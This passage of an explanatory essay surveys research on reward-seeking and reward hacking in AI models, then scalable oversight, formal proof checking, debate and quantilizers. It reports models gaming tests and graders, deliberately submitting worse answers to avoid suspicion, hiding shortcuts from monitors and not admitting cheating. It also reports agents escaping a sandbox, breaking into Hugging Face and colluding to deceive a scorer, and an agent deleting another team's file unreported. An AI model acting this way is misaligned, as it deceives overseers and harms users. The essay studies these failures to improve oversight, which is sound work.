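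This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but it comes from a single training run, and the tested checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released. It also doesn't show that the model had become anything like the perfect maximiser in the earlier calculations. The model gives up nothing by preferring the grader's quotation marks, and the tests were mostly short tasks with no chance to plan for distant reward.

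### Honesty that depends on the grader

The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. One set of documents taught the model that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. In the test, the model had to write code using a restricted tool. To get the access it needed, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool, so it could finish only by breaking the promise.

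| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion multiplied the model's odds of breaking a promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and about 68 in the late one. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

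The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so they do not explain the 87%. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made a large difference, reducing the rate of broken promises to 9%. The model's honesty therefore depended on what it thought would be rewarded. A developer who saw only the 9% might wrongly conclude that training had taught the model to keep promises.

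Both sets of documents reduced the early checkpoint's broken promises well below the original rate, probably because all the documents discussed honesty. Some of the late checkpoint's fall to 9% may have the same cause. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

In one example from the late checkpoint, the model recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests on the code, made the promise and used the tool anyway. The researchers chose this example because it was striking, so it does not show how often the model reasons like this.

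### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

Reward hacking and reward seeking can each occur without the other. The CoastRunners boat, for example, hacked its reward by circling in a lagoon, but it had no concept of a grader. The table gives an example of each combination for a model that writes code.

| | Seeks reward | Does not seek reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Hacks** | Rewrites the tests because it believes that only test results count | Skips difficult tests out of habit |
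| **Does not hack** | Writes honest code because it believes the grader checks for cheating | Writes honest code because the user needs it |

Counting how often the models cheat can't distinguish the two in the bottom row. The reward-seeker might start cheating once it stopped believing that anyone was checking, and training it not to cheat might only teach it more about what graders check.

Hacking and following the grader do seem to go together. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two openly available models to hack by rewarding any code that passed its tests, and both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues then measured how far each model followed the grader on an unrelated question of coding style. For gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points before the hacking training to 86 after it. For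 Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, it rose only from 2 points to 15.

Redwood's researchers had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b picked up hacking faster and reasoned more openly about reward, which fits the larger rise. If the models had learned only to edit test files, their choice of coding style would have little reason to follow the grader more closely. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found wider effects. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to consider harmful goals and cooperate with imagined bad actors, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*.

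### Limits of the belief test

Before using their method on o3, the researchers tried it on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this training had worked less well than the others, and the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader. A change in the gap between two versions of a model is therefore more reliable evidence than the size of a single gap, because if one party's documents happen to be more convincing, that biases every version in a similar way.

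Most of the reported rates come from one trained copy for each pair of beliefs. When the researchers repeated one setting five times, the results varied by four to six points, which is small compared with a gap of 78 points. The five copies used an earlier version of the method and shared most of their documents, so the true variation is probably larger.

A negative result would be harder to interpret. The researchers had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean that it doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. A more capable model might also realise that someone had planted the beliefs and hide its real preferences. The test also does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid modification, although the two would behave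 very differently once the grader had no power over them.

Evidence from inside models avoids some of these problems. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the instructions nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. However, a model can be aware of a grader without choosing the grader's wishes over someone else's.

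### How often models cheat

Most tests measure behaviour without establishing the motive. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, a customer service agent had to share a link for rating its performance, and the researchers checked whether it left the link out more often for angry customers. In another, one of several task files was empty, but the model knew that the grader checked only the format of each answer. A model cheated if it invented an answer without reporting the problem. In the programming settings, one of the tests expected a wrong output, so no correct program could pass them all.

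Every leading model the researchers tested cheated at least sometimes in most of the settings. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, they compared four openly available models with versions the developers had trained further with reinforcement learning. In every pair, the further-trained version cheated more, with relative increases ranging from 32% to 170%. An increase of 170% would mean, for example, going from 10% of runs to 27%. The developers had trained these models heavily on programming and mathematics, and cheating increased more in the programming settings (by 301% on average) than in the others (43%).

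Part of the increase may reflect the models' ability to cheat rather than their inclination to, since some of the original models made too little progress on complicated tasks to get a chance to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also could not see what happened in training, so they don't know whether the models learned particular tricks or a general way of reasoning that leads to them.

Giving a model more time to reason increases the optimisation behind each answer. All six models in this comparison cheated more with high reasoning effort than with low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models cheated at least as often without reasoning as with it. Telling a model not to use a particular trick usually helped, and in the sales setting it reduced cheating almost to zero, but people can only prohibit tricks they have thought of.

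These were mostly models from 2025. Gray Swan, a company that evaluates AI security, has tested newer ones. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds figures for more models and explains that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant.

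| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the same figures for the top and bottom of the table. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

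These rates are imprecise. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be between 1.2% and 7.8%, so the order of the best few models is uncertain, but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared versions of a model before and after reinforcement learning and found that it increased cheating. Gray Swan tested finished products, whose developers had also tried to prevent cheating, and its tracker shows that the best models cheat least, even though they have presumably had a great deal of reinforcement learning. The most likely explanation is that reward on checkable tasks encourages cheating and that developers can remove much of what shows up in tests. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude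 Opus 5.

An average can also hide a weakness. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%, the same rate as GPT-6.2 Astra. A reviewer whose design resembles that scenario should expect cheating in 20% of runs, so the results for each scenario are more useful than the ranking.

### Why a low rate is ambiguous

A low measured rate of cheating could mean that a model rarely cheats, that it rarely gets caught or that the test rarely gives it reason to cheat. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes an example of the second possibility, a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

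If those are shares of all the shortcuts the model took, anyone looking for them by reading its reasoning would have missed about one in nine before the accident and more than one in three after it. If a model took shortcuts in 5% of its runs both before and after, the rate such a reader observed would fall from 4.4% to 3.2% even though the model behaved no better. Training had put optimisation pressure on the reasoning used as evidence as well as on the behaviour. Google gave the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

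Models may also conceal cheating in what they submit. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Asking the model afterwards may not help. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it.

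Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting reward hacking. Efroni therefore plants loopholes in programming tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses one. The count is reliable for the planted loopholes, but a model could still use others.

How often models try to cheat on a test depends partly on how hard the tasks are. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave models unfamiliar programming problems in an environment with every copy of the answer removed. Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, then the underlying database of past versions, and then the whole file system for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. None of these searches could succeed, so a test that counted only successful cheating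 would have missed them all. There would also have been very few searches to record if the problems had all been easy.

Gui regards the searching as a shortcut that models learned in training environments where the answer was available, not as a sign of intelligence. This is close to Turner's view that reward strengthens habits. But a model pursuing a passing grade could also keep searching one place after another. Gui's experiment did not change what the models believed about the grader, so it can't settle which explanation is right.

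Whether an agent cheats can also depend on what it sees other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% went on to cheat, and 34% still did so when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. On a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. A company that tests agents one at a time could therefore see a very different rate of cheating when it deploys a thousand together.

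Someone relying on a low rate of cheating should therefore find out how the testers detected it and whether they counted failed attempts. The test should include tasks as hard as the real ones, and should run the agents in groups if they will work in groups. It also helps to compare the model's reasoning with an independent record of the files it opened and the commands it ran, because penalising the reasoning doesn't change that record.

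### Unwanted or beyond imagination?

People could have imagined all the unwanted strategies in these tests. A dishonest programmer might also edit a test file, invent a summary of a missing article or search a project's history for the answer, and it is easy to see why these strategies work. In many cases, the researchers had already thought of the strategy and built the opportunity for it into the test.

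The most elaborate case happened outside a planned test of cheating. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from an environment meant to have no internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. InternetUA reports that they were trying to find the answers to the benchmark. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. The people who set up the benchmark evidently had not prepared for this, but breaking into a computer to steal answers is an old idea, and people could afterwards explain what had happened.

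In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) argues that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways. This is compatible with Gray Swan's low rates, because a model can cheat less often but more cleverly. It also makes the lack of unimaginable strategies in test results less reassuring. Testers plant the loopholes they can think of and look for behaviour they recognise as cheating, so they would probably miss a strategy nobody understood, or count it as a success.

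## Judging results that people do not understand

When a system gets a high score by a method nobody can follow, people still have to decide whether to accept the result. The decision is easiest when a program can check the result exactly. It is harder when people first have to learn the method from the machine, and hardest when all they can do is look at the result and say whether they approve.

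### Results a program can check

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof also uses. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), it came without a paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that the proof was correct.

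They could do this so quickly because nobody has to understand a formal proof to check it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that such a proof goes all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean's proof checker, called the kernel, tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by those rules. The proof's length, how strange it looks and how persuasively somebody describes it do not affect the result.

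People still have to check some things themselves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, sets out four questions to ask about Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it:

1. Does the formal statement mean what people intended?
2. Does all the code compile, so that Lean can process it without errors?
3. Does the code prove that statement and not a different one?
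4. Does the proof depend on a bug in the kernel?

A proof checker can't tell whether a formal statement means what people intended. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, which would eventually expose the mistake. A mistake that made a statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because the checker would accept the proof.

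People had settled the wording of the Riemann hypothesis in advance. The statement is part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, whose contents human experts check. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described it more than a year before the proof appeared. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. The system searching for a proof could not change what counted as success, whereas the greenhouse agent might be able to alter its counting software.

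This protection is weaker when an AI also writes the definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. According to Xena, the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it, presumably because a mistake in the definitions would probably make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. This is a good reason to doubt that the definitions contain accidental mistakes, but it gives less assurance when a system is rewarded for completing proofs and can adjust the definitions until one succeeds.

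Sometimes the Lean code released with a paper doesn't state the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, Xena counts around 38 for which the code never states the paper's main result. One of these papers is about an algebra question open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the main result, but a reader who saw Lean code beside the paper could easily have assumed it did.

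A system rewarded for accepted proofs could also succeed by finding a bug in the kernel. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, De Moura (2026) warns that AI agents are very effective at finding such bugs. Lean's developers investigated flaws in the kernel twice in August 2026 and have since added four more kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if set theory is consistent. The software that builds con-leche might contain a bug, so they also made a version in another programming language, where the same bug is unlikely to exist.

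Alpöge's proof passed Lean's original kernel, both of these verified kernels and several checkers that outsiders had written. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran these checks on an inert copy of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original files could not affect them.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows how much of a search people can ignore when they have a formal proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents found a case in which the equations "blow up". OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a written proof and a Lean version. The agents took 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens of text, according to company figures quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Writing and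 verifying the Lean version took another 17 hours. Reading the agents' text at 250 words a minute, without sleep, would take more than 700 years, but nobody has to read it because the Lean proof doesn't depend on it.

The exact statement matters here too. Hales lists the result as blowup with forcing, which means that an outside force acts on the fluid. Someone who wanted to know about a fluid with no outside force would have to notice this.

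A valid proof also doesn't show how the system found it. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had spent almost a year on related problems, partly using OpenAI's tools. OpenAI denies having seen their work. Checking the proof in Lean can't settle the dispute over credit or show whether the agents stayed on the computers they had permission to use.

Mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof long before they could explain it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran the whole proof through two proof-checking kernels without finding an error, and began a guide for human readers. By 22 November the guide had 265 pages and still relied on 13 unproved hypotheses. Three days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a Lean version of 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It passed six kernels in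 five hours.

A proof that people can read may still be wrong. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in the draft within hours.

Few designs outside mathematics and programming can be checked this well. The greenhouse owners could ask for a proof that a plan never heats a simulated greenhouse above 30°C, but the proof would apply to the real building only as far as the simulation was accurate. Before they could ask for a proof that the harvest will be good, somebody would have to define exactly what a good harvest is.

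### Methods people can learn afterwards

When people cannot check a machine's result exactly, they may still be able to learn its method well enough to judge it. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested whether a strategy that machines discover can spread among people and persist after the machines are gone.

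In one study, 1,155 paid participants played a game in which they made ten moves through a network. Each move was worth between −50 and 400 points. People tend to avoid losses, but the best strategy was to accept some early on, because they led to the moves worth 400. In one network, always taking the largest immediate reward earned 1,600 points, and the best route earned 2,650.

The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three players in the first generation were machines. The machines could practise on 1,000 networks in the time a person needed for six. Each player in a later generation saw the scores of five players from the generation before, chose one to learn from and tried to copy that player's moves. Players knew that some of the others might be machines but not which ones.

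| | All-human populations | Populations with machines at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy present in every later generation | 0 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Strategy present in only some generations | 1 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Never found | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. Players in the last generation of the mixed populations had never seen a machine play, but they still scored about 229 points more on average than those in the all-human populations. In each generation of the mixed populations, between 30% and 50% of people described the strategy when asked how they played, which means many were doing more than copying moves.

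Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery can last among people if it is hard for them to find, easy enough to learn and clearly better than what they already do. They point out that people seem to have changed how they play Go since AlphaGo. By contrast, AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, makes superhuman predictions but has not yet given biologists new intuitions.

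The experiment gives less reason to think that people can tell a good discovery from a trick. Players decided whom to learn from by looking at scores, and 90% of the first people given the choice picked a machine. That worked because the score was the goal of the game. If the machines had found a way to inflate their scores, players would have learned the trick from them in the same way.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find and teach chess ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, written as a list of numbers with as many zeros as possible. They used AlphaZero's search as well as its network so that they could find concepts that lead to plans, not only ones that describe a single position.

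The researchers kept a concept only if it contained information that was present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games. The concept also had to be teachable, meaning that another AI with no knowledge of it could learn it and use it on a task.

Four of the world's top grandmasters then worked on positions that illustrated the surviving concepts. After seeing AlphaZero's moves, all four became better at finding the moves it would choose. In one position, most players would capture with a rook on the side of the board where the fighting was. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to the back row so it could regroup its pieces on the other side.

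Four people is a very small sample, and some of the improvement could have come from practice at guessing what AlphaZero would play. The teachability test also removed ideas that another AI could not learn. The study therefore shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unusual knowledge, but it does not show how much. Agreement with AlphaZero is a fair measure of learning in chess because AlphaZero wins. In a field without a final score, experts who came to agree with a machine might have picked up its mistakes.

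Learning a method helps most when people can test it themselves. If the greenhouse agent keeps leaving overripe fruit among green tomatoes, the owners could read about ethylene, try the method on one bench and weigh the unspoiled fruit. They would have evidence that does not come from the agent or its camera.

### Results people can only approve of

People can judge some results only by their own impression. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, described an extreme case in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014). An AI designs possible future worlds, people inspect them, and the AI faithfully creates whichever one they approve. A malicious AI could offer a *siren world*, which looks irresistible to the inspectors but hides terrible suffering in details they will never examine. A whole world contains far more detail than any inspection could cover, so there would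 be plenty of room to hide the suffering.

Armstrong argues that the problem can arise without a malicious AI. If a siren world is possible, a search through all possible worlds will include it even if nobody designed it. Genuinely good worlds might outnumber siren worlds, because hiding misery takes extra machinery. But he expects good worlds to score lower than *marketing worlds*, in which everything serves to impress the inspectors, whether or not it hides anything evil. A marketing world could contain puppets that announce all day that they are happy, which happy people going about their lives would not do.

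Adding more checks does not remove the problem. If people rank worlds with a summary score, run automatic tests on the best ones and then inspect the winner themselves, the search will favour a world that scores well, passes the tests and impresses the people.

A reader of the post objected that nobody has the computing power to simulate whole worlds. Armstrong replied that the problem also arises when people ask an AI to simulate the consequences of a choice, glance at the result and approve it. The greenhouse owners would be doing this if they chose a season's plan by looking at predicted pictures of the bench.

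The owners can calculate how likely a plan they approve is to be good. Suppose half of all plans are good, and the owners approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved plan then has a 90% chance of being good. If an agent learns to present bad plans so well that the owners approve 90% of those too, the chance falls to 50%, the same as if they had not looked. The owners have to measure both approval rates on plans that this agent produced, because their record with ordinary plans can't show how easily the agent could fool them.

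Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu studied a smaller version of the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their example, an AI operates a vault to protect a diamond. A learned model predicts what the vault's camera will show under any given plan, and people choose a plan whose predicted video ends with the diamond in place. But the video would look the same if a thief took the diamond and left a picture of it in front of the camera. A strong enough search could select a plan that leads to this.

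To predict the video correctly, the model may well have to represent the theft in its internal activity. Christiano and colleagues asked how people could extract that knowledge. The obvious approach is to train a second network, called a *reporter*, to read the model's internal activity and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would train it on cases where they know the answer.

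Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training: one that translates what the model knows, and one that works out what a person watching the video would say. Their answers differ only when the video would fool the person, and people cannot reliably label those cases correctly. If such a case got into the training data, people would probably label it wrongly, and training would then favour the reporter that imitates them. Likewise, the greenhouse agent's experience fit both the bench hypothesis and the picture hypothesis equally well.

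Christiano and colleagues considered many ways to train the reporter, and for each they described a possible situation in which training would still produce the imitator. For example, favouring simpler reporters fails if the model uses concepts so unfamiliar that translating them is more complicated than imitating a person. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so their results do not show that ordinary training usually produces the imitator.

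### Learned judges

Replacing the human inspector with a learned judge makes inspection cheaper, but it also lets the system test outputs on the judge millions of times. The system can find outputs that the judge wrongly approves, even if the judge is far more capable than the system.

The clearest evidence comes from KataGo, a freely available Go program that plays much better than any person. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing power that went into training KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength.

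The attacking program won by steering the game into unusual positions that KataGo evaluated incorrectly, which led KataGo to make serious blunders, and not by playing Go well. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. KataGo remained vulnerable even after further training against the attack.

KataGo plays using a learned estimate of who is winning, much as a learned judge estimates which answer is better. Its high average accuracy did not protect it, because the opponent needed only one kind of position that KataGo misjudged and a way to reach it repeatedly. Raychev and colleagues found similar evidence in experiments with story-writing models.

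### Getting help from other AI systems

The main reply to these worries is that checking an answer is often easier than finding one, and that AI can help people check. Solving a sudoku may take an hour, but checking the finished grid takes a minute. If people can't fully check a plan, a second AI could point them to the part most likely to be wrong.

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a version of this called *debate* in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person who knows less than either of them decides which one wins. Only the winner earns reward, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The owners of the greenhouse don't have time to empty every crate, but if the agent hid soft fruit at the bottom of the crates, its opponent could tell them which one to empty.

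Debate could greatly reduce how much a judge has to check. Suppose an argument rests on ten claims, each of those rests on ten more, and each of those rests on ten simple facts. A judge working alone would have to check all 1,000 facts. In a debate, the opponent picks the weakest claim at each level, so the judge has to check only one fact.

This works only if the opponent knows where the mistake is. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described a problem they had seen in experiments with human debaters, which they called *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater can make a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither side can find the faulty step. An opponent that has to pick one of the 1,000 facts at random has a 0.1% chance of picking the false one. It could insist that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument.

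In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed a different form of debate to deal with this. One system breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They prove that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent, as long as the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. Many real arguments may not meet this condition.

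Experiments with language models have given mixed results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models debated questions about stories that the judges could not read. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88%, and that of weaker models acting as judges from 48% to 76%. Judges also did better when the debaters were more persuasive. But the debaters could quote from the story, and a program showed the judges which quotations were genuine, so part of the evidence had been checked exactly.

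Those judges lacked information, but a judge faced with a result beyond human understanding may have all the information and be unable to use it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate helped weak models judge answers to questions about a text that only the debaters could see. When the judges had the same information as the debaters, they did not consistently do better with debate than when answering alone.

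The size of the gap in ability also matters. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often weaker models could successfully oversee a model 400 Elo points stronger, a gap that means odds of about ten to one in the stronger model's favour. Their estimates allowed for a chain of models of intermediate strength, each overseeing the next. The estimated success rate was 52% in a debate game but only 10% in a game about finding hidden flaws in code, and both rates fell further for larger gaps.

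A simpler approach uses one AI as a critic. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false reports. This works well for code because a person can usually test a reported bug by running the program. Criticisms of a social policy or a business strategy are often harder to test.

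These experiments all used models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. They mostly used existing models, or selected among a few of their answers, and did not train a system against one judge for as long as KataGo's opponent practised. If debate is used in large-scale training, the training will reward debaters for whatever persuades the judge, true or not. Before relying on debate, designers should run debates in which they secretly know the answer and measure how often the judge picks the right side as training continues.

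### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Models have advanced fastest on tasks with exact checks, at least partly because a program can grade millions of attempts at little cost. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on these tasks and on open-ended ones. They tested whether leading agents could carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve.

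The rejections suggest that experts can still recognise poor work in their own field, at least when no one has trained the agents to win their approval. But if a developer rewarded agents for writing papers that reviewers accept, acceptance would become as unreliable a sign of quality as the greenhouse owners' ratings.

People can often find a way to check part of an open-ended result. Someone judging a research paper can rerun its experiments on new data, or ask the agent to predict results that nobody has yet and score the predictions later. The developer can also keep a group of reviewers whose opinions never affect the reward. If papers keep improving in the eyes of the reviewers who supply the reward but not of the others, the agent is probably learning to please its graders.

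## Choosing a limit on optimisation

Every grader approves some bad results, and a strong enough search will find them. Designers who can't remove the errors from a reward can still limit how strongly the system optimises it, or build a system that doesn't optimise it at all. These methods protect against different failures, and most give up some reward.

### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* picks at random among fairly good actions instead of taking the best one. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A quantilizer needs a trusted source that gives each action a probability, such as records of what human growers do. It ranks the actions by expected reward, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the source's probability, and draws one of them at random. With q at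 100% it imitates the growers, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions that growers sometimes take.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the source, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the source's, even for harms nobody has thought of. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. A random pick will probably be sound, but picking the apple that scores highest on a flawed test might turn up the rotten one.

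Suppose growers have a one-in-a-million chance each day of doing something that ruins the crop. If q is 1%, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 10,000 a day, or about 1.4% over a 140-day season. If q is one in a million, the daily limit is 100%, which gives no protection.

Designers can choose q by calculating the guaranteed value of the result. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true performance into the reward and a hidden part that the reward leaves out. If the hidden part is never positive, and the source's hidden harm averages k, then

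guaranteed value = average reward of the top fraction q − k/q

The table assumes that growers' plans put an average of 60 kg a week on the packing scale, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 kg. Hidden harm averages the equivalent of 0.5 kg.

| q | Average weight (kg) | Most the hidden harm could be (kg) | Guaranteed value (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60.0 | 0.5 | 59.5 |
| 50% | 68.0 | 1 | 67.0 |
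| 10% | 77.5 | 5 | 72.5 |
| 5% | 80.6 | 10 | 70.6 |
| 1% | 86.7 | 50 | 36.7 |
| 0.1% | 93.7 | 500 | −406.3 |

A q of about 10% gives the best guarantee. Taylor proved that no other strategy gives a better one if the designers know nothing about the hidden harm except its average under the source.

The full guarantee holds only if the hidden part is never positive. For example, growers may spend some weeks checking for disease, which is useful but adds nothing to the weight on the scale. The top 10% of weeks by weight may be the ones in which they skipped these checks. Carey allows for a limited hidden benefit, which weakens the guarantee. If hidden benefits and harms can both be any size, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

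The average harm is also hard to measure when disasters are rare. As with the audited plans, 1,000 records without a ruined crop would show only that the rate is probably below about 3 in 1,000. With q at 1%, the chance of a ruined crop could then be as high as about 30%.

According to MIRI, quantilizers also behave poorly when they make repeated choices. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps on three different days, and growers take each step 1% of the time. They would take all three about once in a million seasons. A quantilizer that chooses each day separately with q at 1% could take every step with certainty. If it chose a plan for all three days at once, the chance of it taking all three steps would be at most one in 10,000. Designers therefore have to apply q to the longest plan that could do harm, and they need a trusted source of whole plans.

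Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately bad rewards. In one, a car between two hills had to reach a finishing line but earned reward for being further to the right. In another, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which players could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained to maximise the reward gamed it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better on the true goal. But a quantilizer clearly beat an agent that imitated every human demonstration only in the hopping task, with q at 1%. In the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even in pinball, the only task where a theoretical guarantee applied.

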